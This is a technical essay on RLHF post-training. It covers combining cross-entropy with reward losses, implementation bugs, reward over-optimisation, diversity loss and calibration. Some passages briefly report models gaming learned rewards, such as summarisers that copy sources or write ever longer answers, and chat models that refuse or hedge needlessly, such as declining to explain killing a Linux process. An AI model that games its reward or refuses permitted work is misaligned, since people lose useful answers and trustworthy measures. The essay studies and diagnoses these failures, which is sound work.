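The multiplier $\hat{A}$ measures how good the text is, the indicator can switch off an update that would destabilise training, and $\pi_{ref}$ is whichever distribution the method divides by. If $\pi_{ref}$ is the current model, the last parts combine into $\hat{A}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the form that both halves of the combined loss share. The paper's method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), uses reinforcement learning when the model's sampled answers are usually correct and supervised fine-tuning otherwise, so μ is in effect always 0 or 1.

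### Corrected baselines and the case for stages

Researchers claim that most of these methods have an advantage over staged training, but the comparison depends on how well they ran the staged version. Limozin and colleagues found that many had not run it well. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had a bug that affected developers who kept the optimiser in main memory to save space on the graphics cards. When the code split a batch into several pieces, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. This weakened the supervised baselines but not the mixed methods, which ran on different software.

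Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% after supervised fine-tuning with both the optimiser bug and the averaging bug. Fixing the optimiser bug raised the score to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. Settings mattered just as much. Fu and colleagues trained their supervised baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other projects used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it scored 48.3%, compared with 53.8% with the usual settings.

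They then compared corrected staged training with five mixed methods on the same 46,000 maths problems. LUFFY mixes reference answers with the sampled ones, and ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Six maths tests, average | Three other tests, average | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.2 | 52.4 | Three runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | Three runs |
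| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | As published |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | As published |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | One new run |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | One new run |

The new run of LUFFY scored below its published 50.1 on maths, so it may understate the method's performance, but even the published score is well below that of staged training. SRFT keeps its lead outside maths. Staged training averaged 43.7% on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method.

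Mixing from the start failed with Llama, which had been trained on little maths reasoning. At first it almost never solved a problem, so the reward gave it almost nothing to learn from, and the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly. After supervised fine-tuning, it received about 60% of the available reward in the first steps of reinforcement learning. This reason for starting with supervised fine-tuning is weaker with a reward learned from people, because a reward model gives a graded score to every answer, including bad ones.

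Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD, but they list LLaMA-Factory, the library Zhang and colleagues used for their supervised stage, as having the averaging bug. The optimiser bug would also have affected Zhang and colleagues if they kept the optimiser in main memory. CHORD's lead of about four points over staged training on AMC is therefore uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with corrected code.

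In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied what the supervised stage contributes, using two types of arithmetic puzzle, one easier to solve forwards and the other backwards. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then used reinforcement learning on harder puzzles. All three models began at about 80% on the easy puzzles. On the harder ones, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model passed 95% because reinforcement learning taught it which method suited which puzzle. Reinforcement learning did not produce a method that was absent from the supervised examples.

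If this holds for question answering, the variety of the reference answers may matter more than the weight given to them. If every answer in a dataset is a short phrase, the reward cannot select longer ones. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained only in stages and did not test a combined loss.

Song and colleagues' results are more favourable to mixing. They trained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on reasoning puzzles. One version went through the training stages in sequence. The other was trained on worked solutions during the last part of pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, the mixed version reached higher accuracy and solved a wider range of puzzles. This contradicts Limozin and colleagues less than it seems to, because the mixed version had also learned from solutions before the reward was introduced. The two studies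 still disagree about whether to keep training on solutions after that point, and their model sizes and kinds of data differ too much to settle the question.

### Tests closer to human preference

Nearly all these comparisons use maths, puzzles or tool calls, where a program checks the answer. Zhang and colleagues ran one closer to ordinary question answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions that need an explanation, using another language model as the judge and taking reference answers from a medical reasoning dataset. The starting model scored 67.5, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 76.8. CHORD-μ reached 80.6 and CHORD-φ 81.3.

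The gain is larger than the one on tool use, but the change in answer length is larger too. Answers averaged 685 tokens with reinforcement learning alone and 1,395 and 1,128 tokens with the two CHORD versions, while the reference answers averaged only 550. Judges of this kind often favour longer answers, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment also didn't include a staged version for comparison, and no person rated the answers. Human ratings hardly changed across the weights that Ouyang and colleagues tried for InstructGPT, but its cross-entropy term used ordinary text instead of reference answers.

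### A procedure for choosing the weight

Before choosing the weight, a developer should decide how to compute the two losses. A sensible default is to average both over all the answer tokens in the batch, subtract a baseline from the reward, and record the reward's typical spread. A quick way to check for bugs is to process one batch whole and then in pieces, and confirm that the update is the same.

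The next step is a small sweep. The two gradients, measured on the starting model, give the λ at which they are equally long, and five runs can use 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times that value. The sweep should also include a run with the reward alone and a staged run. The staged run needs its own search over the learning rate and the length of the supervised stage, because any combined loss can look good next to an untuned staged run. If the starting model already follows instructions, a decaying weight is also worth testing. All runs need to continue well past the initial dip, because in both the toy case and CHORD some weights look bad early and do well later.

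A second reward model, trained on separate judgements, can narrow the candidate weights to two or three. People then compare answers from models trained with those weights against the staged model's answers on held-out questions, without knowing which system wrote which. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 points, so a 55% win rate is weak evidence of an improvement. With 400, it is 2.5 points, and 55% is two standard errors above an even split. Picking the best of several weights also favours lucky results, so the winner needs another comparison on new questions. If it doesn't beat the staged model there, the staged model is preferable because it is simpler to run.

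The developer should write down the stopping rule before the final run. One workable rule is to save a copy of the model at regular intervals and have people compare each new copy with the best earlier one on about 200 questions. Training stops when two new copies in a row fail to win more than half of the comparisons that aren't ties, and the best earlier copy becomes the final model. The training reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it may keep rising after the answers stop improving. With a decaying weight, the count of failed copies should start only once μ reaches its final value, or the rule may end the run during the dip.

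## Running the training and recognising failures

A training run repeats one step many times, and each step uses three or four models. Some of the easiest mistakes to make worsen the answers without producing an error message.

### One training step

The version below samples several answers to each question and uses the mean reward of the other answers as the baseline.

```
Given: answering model π (in training), reference model π_ref (frozen),
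       reward model R (frozen), weights λ and β

 1. Draw B questions x.
 2. Sample K answers y to each question from π.
 3. Score each answer: s = R(x, y), read at the answer's end token.
 4. Measure the drift: k = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).
 5. Subtract the KL cost: r' = s − β·k.
 6. Compute each answer's advantage:
      a = r' − mean of r' over the other K−1 answers to that question.
 7. Draw a separate batch for cross-entropy: reference answers y*
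    with their questions, or ordinary text.
 8. Build a mask m for each batch: 1 on answer tokens and the end token,
    0 on questions, retrieved passages and padding.
 9. Run π on both batches and compute
      L_CE     = −sum(m · log π(y*_t)) / sum(m)
      L_reward = −sum(m · a · log π(y_t)) / sum(m)
10. Add the terms: L = L_CE + λ·L_reward.
11. Compute the gradient of L, treating a as a constant, and update π.
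12. Log s, k, entropy, L_CE and answer length.
    Every few dozen steps, run the fixed tests.
```

Suppose the model samples four answers to the question about the tides: "The Moon" twice, the good explanation once and "The wind" once. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.0, and there is no drift on the first step. Each answer's baseline is the mean of the other three rewards. For the good explanation the baseline is 0.13, so its advantage is 1.0 − 0.13 = 0.87. Each copy of "The Moon" has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and "The wind" has an advantage of 0.0 − 0.47 = −0.47.

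Without the mask, the cross-entropy term would also train the model to write questions and retrieved passages, which are often much longer than the answers. For ordinary text, which has no question, the mask removes only the padding.

PPO replaces the baseline in step 6 with a fourth model, the value model, which Lambert describes as another large language model that learns during the run. It predicts the reward still to come at each token, so two tokens in the same answer can get different advantages. Wu and colleagues train theirs by minimising the squared error of its predictions.

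| Model | What it supplies | Work in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model | Sampled answers, log-probabilities, entropy | Writes answers token by token, then runs forwards and backwards on both batches |
| Reward model | Score of each answer | One forward pass |
| Reference model | Log-probabilities for the drift | One forward pass |
| Value model (PPO only) | Baseline at each token | One forward pass, plus its own training |

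Sampling usually takes the most time, because the model writes a 200-token answer in 200 successive steps while the other models read it in one pass. Memory is the other constraint. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early summarisation system on eight H100 graphics cards, moving the reference and reward models to the computer's main memory for their 6.9-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward and value models at 6 billion parameters even for their largest answering model, because larger ones were less stable to train and required much more computation.

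The cross-entropy batch takes less compute because it needs no sampling, but a team may not have the text it wants. *Safe RLHF* (2023) computed the "pretraining" term on Stanford Alpaca, a supervised dataset, for lack of access to pretraining data. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) describes the same substitution for a model that also reads images. Using supervised data brings the method closer to cross-entropy on reference answers, so the references may conflict with the reward.

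### Mistakes that raise no error

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details, and one that matters for almost any combined loss is the choice of padding token. Developers often use the end token as padding. The mask that hides padding then also hides the real end token, so supervised training never teaches the model to stop, and its answers run on. These long answers can look like the result of a reward model that favours length. Using a separate padding token fixes the problem.

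A reward model produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end token is the answer's score. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the number is 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark just before it, and −1.83 one token before that. An off-by-one error therefore gives a plausible number that is not the answer's score. Answers that reach the length limit have no end token, so they need a separate scoring rule. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave a fixed score of −1 to samples that did not end where they should.

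The third detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same answer a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable. Turning it off avoids this and also makes it possible to check the setup. Before the first update, the answering model and the reference model are identical, so the measured drift on every answer should be zero up to rounding. If it is not, there is an error in the padding, the masks or the copy of the weights.

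### Quantities to plot

| Quantity | Healthy run | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward on held-out questions | Rises quickly, then flattens | Jumps suddenly, or climbs while correctness falls |
| KL from the reference model | Starts at zero, rises, and levels off under a penalty | Grows faster and faster |
| Entropy | Falls slowly and levels off | Drops towards zero |
| Cross-entropy on held-out text | Flat for ordinary text; falls and then levels off for reference answers | Rises and stays up |
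| Answer length | Shifts early, then settles | Keeps growing, or many answers hit the limit |
| Correctness on a fixed question set | Steady or rising | Falls for several checks in a row |

The reward plot should show the reward model's raw score, without the KL penalty. Otherwise a rise in the penalty can hide a rise in the score.

Some fall in entropy is normal. Tomihari measured it falling during reinforcement learning and attributes this to the model mostly sampling answers it already gives high probability, so that rewarding them raises their probability further. The entropy plot is most useful alongside a few sampled answers. If entropy is low and ten answers to the same open question are nearly identical, the model has lost variety.

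Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they set a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the KL was above the target and lowering it by up to 2% when the KL was below.

A reasonable minimum for measuring correctness is 500 questions with short, checkable answers. At 70% correct, the standard error is about two points, so a one-point dip is too small to distinguish from noise. A larger dip early in the run can be temporary, as it was for Zhang and colleagues when the reference answers were in an unfamiliar style.

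### Reward over-optimisation

Measuring directly how far a rising reward departs from what people prefer would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" judge in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised an answering model against a smaller reward model, by PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold judge.

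The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The score peaks where the derivative, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero, which is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL is 7.4. At a KL of 25 it has dropped to 0.98, and at about 55 it is back to zero, where it started, although the small model would rate these answers the best so far.

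Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their scores could be pushed further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A larger answering model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

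Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is noise in the reward model. If the noise is independent of true quality and has half the variance of true quality, only two thirds of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. Noise like this shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT, where optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

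In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. This seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where human ratings were poor without a penalty. But a fixed-length run without a penalty may continue past the point where quality peaks, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result could depend on the settings. They did not test a cross-entropy term, which could in principle do more than a penalty because reference answers carry information about quality that does not come from the reward model.

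The gold judge is also a limitation, because it is from the same family as the models it tests and cannot reveal errors that human judges make. For question answering, the paper reports only that results on WebGPT's task looked similar.

Retraining the reward model on new answers should delay the fall. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the drift adds up evenly over $k$ rounds, the formula predicts a gain of $b\,d\log k$. In the example, one round at a KL of 25 gives 0.98 and two rounds give 2.71, but Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. Ziegler and colleagues took retraining to the extreme by having people label answers continuously during the run. A bug in any part then stopped everything, and they often noticed that label quality had dropped only after the run had finished. They recommend working in batches: collecting labels, freezing the reward model, training, and repeating.

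Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given number of labels can take a model. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and $M$ comparisons are available, their upper bound on the gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws improves only as the square root of $\log N$. With $p = 1$, raising $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the second limit by about 11%. The KL a run can usefully spend therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels.

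Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, they optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reweighting answers, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. More labels therefore permit more drift, but a developer should not use $\log M$ as the KL target for a PPO run.

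### Reward, training objective and evaluation

Over-optimisation is one case of a more general problem that Lambert and Calandra (2023) call objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling*. They point out that RLHF has three parts with no numerical connection between them: the reward model, the training of the answering model, and the final evaluation. Developers train the reward model to agree with held-out preferences, train the answering model to raise the reward, and then judge it with tests that neither stage used. As a result, each part can improve by its own measure while the system gets worse.

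The paper argues from familiar examples and reports no experiment. Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process. ChatGPT gave needlessly long answers, hedged, refused requests and repeated phrases. Lambert and Calandra also criticise the habit of spending extra computation to find a "stable" run in which reward keeps rising. Choosing among runs by their reward optimises further against the reward model, which makes mismatch more likely.

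With a combined loss, developers can mistake cross-entropy, as well as reward, for answer quality. Held-out cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts the reference answers, so if those are poor, it can improve while people like the model's answers less. The fixed question set and the human comparisons are the only checks that neither term of the loss optimises directly.

DPO removes one of the gaps, since the answering model is also the reward model, but the gap to the evaluation remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and related methods. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL, but did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The smaller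 models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Fluent text from a reversed reward

Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that developers of a combined loss should know about. They were training a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a reward model fitted to human choices, when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. They say that reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore learned to get the worst possible ratings while still writing natural language. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

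Their account gives no formulas, but the arithmetic is probably as follows. Reversing the whole penalised reward, $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the model for drifting away from normal text. Reversing the penalty a second time gives $-r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which keeps the text normal but pushes its content to be as bad as possible.

In the toy case with β = 0.1, training on the correct objective ends almost entirely on the good explanation, B, at a KL of 1.20. Training on the reversed objective ends with "The wind" 75% of the time and "The Moon" the rest, at a KL of 0.81. The KL plot would look normal, and a plot of the reversed reward would look good, climbing from −0.40 to −0.05. The error shows only in the reward model's raw score, which falls from 0.40 to 0.05.

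A cross-entropy term would make a bug in the reward harder to notice, because it keeps the text fluent. Fluent samples are therefore no evidence that the reward is sound, and a person has to read them for content.

Printed formulas can cause these errors. Lambert and Calandra print the reward model's loss as $\log(1 + e^{r_{chosen} - r_{rejected}})$, which falls as the rejected answer's score rises, so the exponent should have the opposite sign. Ziegler and colleagues' formula lacks a minus sign, and *Safe RLHF* prints the cross-entropy term without its logarithm. Copying that last formula exactly would multiply the term's gradient by the probability of the whole answer, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 tokens at a probability of 0.5 each, so the term would have almost no effect.

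Two short tests catch most of these mistakes. The first is to compute the reward model's loss by hand for a pair in which the preferred answer scores 1 higher. The loss should be 0.31, and a reversed formula gives 1.31. The second is to run a single update on a few questions with the cross-entropy term off, and check that the highest-scoring answer has become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest letting labelers stop the training if they see something badly wrong, an idea modelled on the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line.

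### Failures, signs and remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or garbled text | Entropy near zero, KL rising sharply, held-out cross-entropy rising | Return to the last good copy and raise β or the cross-entropy weight; check dropout and learning rate |
| Ever longer answers | Length climbs with reward while correctness stalls | Check the end token first; then collect comparisons in which a short good answer beats a long one |
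| Refusal to commit | More hedges and refusals on questions with known answers | Compare reward scores for firm and hedged correct answers; add preference pairs in which needless hedging loses |
| Copying the reference answer's style | Length and phrasing match the references; held-out cross-entropy falls but reward does not rise | Lower the cross-entropy weight, or rewrite the references in the model's usual style |
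| No gain over supervised fine-tuning | Reward and KL barely move, or reward rises and people see no difference | Test best-of-64 with the reward model; if people prefer those answers, raise λ or lower β, and if not, improve the labels |
| Lost skill on other tasks | Reading tests fall with and without examples in the prompt | Add ordinary text to the cross-entropy batch, or average the weights with the starting model's |

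The first failure is the easiest to recognise. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without a KL penalty, and it wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly" and continued in the same way.

Other failures do not show up in any of the six plots. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the models had mostly learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of their sentences were copied whole from the source. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalise false statements but had not mentioned copying, and suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick check of accuracy.

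Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 20 of 30 from a model that had supervised fine-tuning before the same reward training and copied much less. A system that answers from retrieved passages could learn the same habit. A high share of answer sentences that appear word for word in the passages would be a sign of this, and logging that share takes one line of code.

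### Diagnosing a run from made-up curves

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose a team trains a question answering system with a learned reward, cross-entropy on ordinary text, and β = 0.002. KL is per answer, and entropy and cross-entropy are per token.

| Step | Mean reward | KL | Entropy | Held-out cross-entropy | Answer length (tokens) | Correct, of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
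| 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 140 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 3 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 155 | 65% |
| 200 | 1.05 | 8 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 170 | 67% |
| 300 | 1.41 | 17 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 245 | 66% |
| 400 | 1.78 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.61 | 330 | 62% |
| 500 | 2.10 | 48 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 410 | 58% |

Step 500 has the highest reward, but correctness peaks at step 200 and then falls by nine points, about three standard errors, so the fall is probably real. Entropy declines gradually and held-out cross-entropy is flat, which rules out garbled text. A higher cross-entropy weight is also unlikely to help, since the model still predicts ordinary text as well as it did at the start.

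Answer length changes more than any other curve after step 200. A missing end token is an unlikely cause, because it would have made answers too long from the first step. The team can confirm this by counting the answers that hit the length limit. The team can then ask the step-500 model for one-sentence answers to the 500 questions. If correctness returns to about 67%, the model can still answer the questions, and the extra text is causing the errors. If it stays at 58%, the model has lost some ability, and the last remedy in the table of failures applies.

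If the short answers recover, the likely cause is a reward model that favours length, combined with a KL penalty too weak to limit the drift. From step 200 to step 300, the reward rises by 0.36 while the KL rises by 9, a gain of 0.04 per unit of KL, but the penalty is only 0.002 per unit. Between steps 100 and 200, the gain was 0.086 per unit. With a β of about 0.06, the reward gain would therefore exceed the penalty until roughly step 200 and fall below it afterwards.

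If Gao and colleagues are right that a penalty works like early stopping, rerunning with β = 0.06 would produce a model similar to the copy the team saved at step 200, which needs no further training. To do better, the team needs a better reward model, so the next batch of labels should compare answers from steps 300 to 500 with shorter answers to the same questions. After retraining the reward model on these labels, the team can continue from step 200 and check whether answer length stabilises.

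## Measuring fluency against human preference

In the invented run, the model predicted ordinary text as well at step 500 as at the start, but it got more questions wrong. A single quality score could have hidden this, because fluency and usefulness can change separately. Fluency covers grammar, coherence and, roughly, the text's probability under a language model. People also want an answer to be correct and direct, to cite sources they can check, and to have a suitable length and tone. A developer who combines these qualities into one rating can't tell which of them a change in λ has affected.

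### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Count errors per 100 words | Fluent nonsense passes, and a bare "The Moon" counts as a fragment |
| Coherence | Readers rate how well the sentences follow from one another | False statements in good order |
| Perplexity | A separate language model scores how predictable each token is | Good but unusual wording scores badly, repetition scores well |
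| Correctness | Check answers to questions with known answers | Open questions, where several answers can be good |
| Directness | Check whether the first sentence answers the question | Questions that need a caveat first |
| Sources | Check whether the cited passage supports each claim | Passages that are themselves wrong or one-sided |
| Length | Count words | What the words contain |
| Tone | Readers rate politeness and confidence | Flattery, which readers may enjoy |

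Perplexity is the usual automatic stand-in for fluency. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p$ comes from a language model other than the one under test. A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

A ten-token sentence explaining that the highest tides come at syzygy, when the Sun, Earth and Moon line up, has a perplexity of 4.7 if "syzygy" has a probability of 0.0001 and the other nine tokens have 0.5 each. A phrase that repeats until every token has a probability of 0.9 gets 1.1, a far better score. Hosking and Riedel's question generator came to repeat itself for this reason when they rewarded it for predictable text.

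A sensible target is therefore the perplexity range of good human answers to the same questions, and a value far below that range is as much a warning as one far above it. The scoring model should not be the frozen reference model, because perplexity would then mostly measure drift, which the KL plot already shows.

### Five invented runs on one plot

Suppose a team sets aside 400 open questions and 500 with short, checkable answers, and trains five versions of a model that differ only in λ. For each open question, readers see one version's answer beside the starting model's, in random order and without labels, and choose the one they would rather have received. The five win rates are comparable because each measures a version against the same starting model.

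Other readers rate the writing from 1 to 5. They see the answer without the question, so they can't mark it down for not answering the question. Someone with the sources at hand and no time limit checks correctness separately. All the figures below are invented.

| λ | Fluency (1–5) | Preferred to the starting model | Correct, of 500 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy only) | 4.4 | 50% | 66% | 70 |
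| 0.3 | 4.0 | 54% | 67% | 85 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 61% | 69% | 95 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 66% | 61% | 190 |
| Reward only | 3.2 | 63% | 55% | 240 |

```
Fluency (1–5)
 4.4 |    ● λ=0
 4.2 |                          ● λ=1
 4.0 |            ○ λ=0.3
 3.8 |                                    ● λ=3
 3.6 |
 3.4 |
 3.2 |                              ○ reward only
     +----|---------|---------|---------|----
          50        55        60        65
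          Preferred to the starting model (%)
```

An open circle marks a run that another run beats on both scales. On both, the run at λ = 0.3 does worse than the run at λ = 1, and the reward-only run does worse than the run at λ = 3. The filled circles form a Pareto frontier, along which improving on one scale means doing worse on the other.

The team should retrain the model at λ = 0.3 with a different random seed before dropping that setting. Nothing in the loss suggests fluency should dip at 0.3 and recover at 1, so the dip may come from one unlucky run. The seven-point gap in preference is also only about two standard errors.

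The five-point gain in preference when λ rises from 1 to 3 is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may not be real. Correctness, which neither axis of the plot measures, falls by eight points, or about 2.7 standard errors, while the answers double in length. The team should choose λ = 1 and write the correctness score next to each point on the plot so that nobody picks a weight from the two axes alone.

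### Lost variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of variety in a model's outputs after reward training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning on about 120,000 posts, then with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons, with a KL penalty at β = 0.05.

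They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both models and measured variety in three ways. They counted distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. They used a separate model to turn each summary into a vector and measured how far apart the vectors were. They also used a language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, to measure how often the summaries disagreed. After PPO, the summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning, but they contradicted each other about as often as before.

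Kirk and colleagues also compared single summaries of different posts. The PPO model's summaries were slightly more alike than the supervised model's, which suggests that it had settled on one style regardless of the input. Best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model used the same reward model but did not have this effect on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of diversity.

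With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model beat the human-written references more often than the supervised model did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the PPO model had never trained on.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both quality and the variety of summaries for a single post fell. According to the formula for the reward-tilted reference, variety should have risen, but the formula describes the best possible model, and PPO may not reach it.

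In question answering, sixteen similar replies do no harm if the question has one right answer. But best-of-64 sampling, which gave WebGPT and GopherCite their largest gains, works only if the samples differ. Kirk and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the better choice for systems that sample many outputs and filter them.

The finding may not carry over to longer answers. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in initial diversity tests on models that follow general instructions, and they suspect that their measures suit only short outputs. Other researchers have studied different kinds of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from that of its finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. The Kempner Institute's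 *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* examines the variety of ideas a model expresses when it simulates many people.

### Confidence in an answer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes pretrained models as often well calibrated. It warns that models may lose this calibration after human-feedback training, because their probabilities shift towards the answers that were already likely.

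Training on a reward can make a model overconfident even when the reward is calibrated. Suppose a model gives 1969 a probability of 0.7 and 1968 a probability of 0.3 as the year of some event, and it is right 70% of the time on questions like this. The reward model scores the two answers 0.7 and 0.3, matching how often such answers are right. Training to the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of 1969 by exp(0.4/0.1), about 55. The model then gives 1969 a probability of 99.2%, although such answers are still right only 70% of the time.

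A cross-entropy term counteracts this if the reference answers reflect the same uncertainty. If 70% of the reference answers to such questions give the equivalent of 1969, the combined loss without a KL penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability 0.77 for λ = 1 and 0.94 for λ = 10. No experiment covered here tests whether the cross-entropy term has this effect in a real system.

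The newer tests use automatic rewards. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that training on checkable rewards weakens the link between an answer's probability and its correctness. One remedy is to have the model write a confidence score after its answer and to reward that score too. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measure success by coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of questions a system can answer with an error rate of 5% or less, starting with the answers it is most confident in.

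Suppose a model gets 73 of 100 questions right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. The system can only accept all the answers or none, and accepting all of them means 27% errors, so its coverage is zero. If the scores instead ranked the answers well enough that the top 40 contained only two errors, coverage would be at least 40%.

Earlier methods push each score towards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which bunches the scores at the two ends. Rodriguez and Rohrbach instead pool answers to many questions and find the threshold that would keep errors within a given tolerance. They reward the model for scoring correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and for using varied scores.

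A model trained on maths had coverage on maths tests of 0.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 0.8% with an earlier confidence reward and 42.4% with the new method. Its accuracy was 70.3%, 73.1% and 73.1% respectively. For a second model, trained on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the new method raised coverage on other subjects from 12.3% to 23.6%. Outside maths, the maths-trained model was less accurate with the new method (53.6%) than with the earlier one (56.6%). These results show that a reward can teach a model to rank its answers, but none of the rewards came from people.

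### RLearner-LLM and the independence of its measures

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, aimed to improve the logic of explanations for multiple-choice exam questions in biology, medicine and law without making them less fluent. They fine-tuned three models on 13,211 student-written explanations. They then sampled several explanations for each of 500 questions, scored them, and used DPO without an added cross-entropy term to train on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring ones.

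Bao and colleagues combined an entailment score with a rating from a 7-billion-parameter "verifier". The entailment score, computed by a small language-inference model, is the probability that the explanation implies the text of the correct option. The verifier gives ratings from 1 to 5 and was meant to keep the writing clear. They argue that entailment alone teaches a model to repeat the answer in short snippets, while the verifier alone favours length.

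Entailment rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. LLaMA-2 had the largest gains, including a rise from 0.06 to 0.32 on one set of biology questions. The paper also reports the verifier's scores, and the results are less favourable when both measures are counted.

| Model | Entailment rose | Verifier score rose | Both rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 5 of 5 subjects | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
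| Qwen3-8B | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B-it | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

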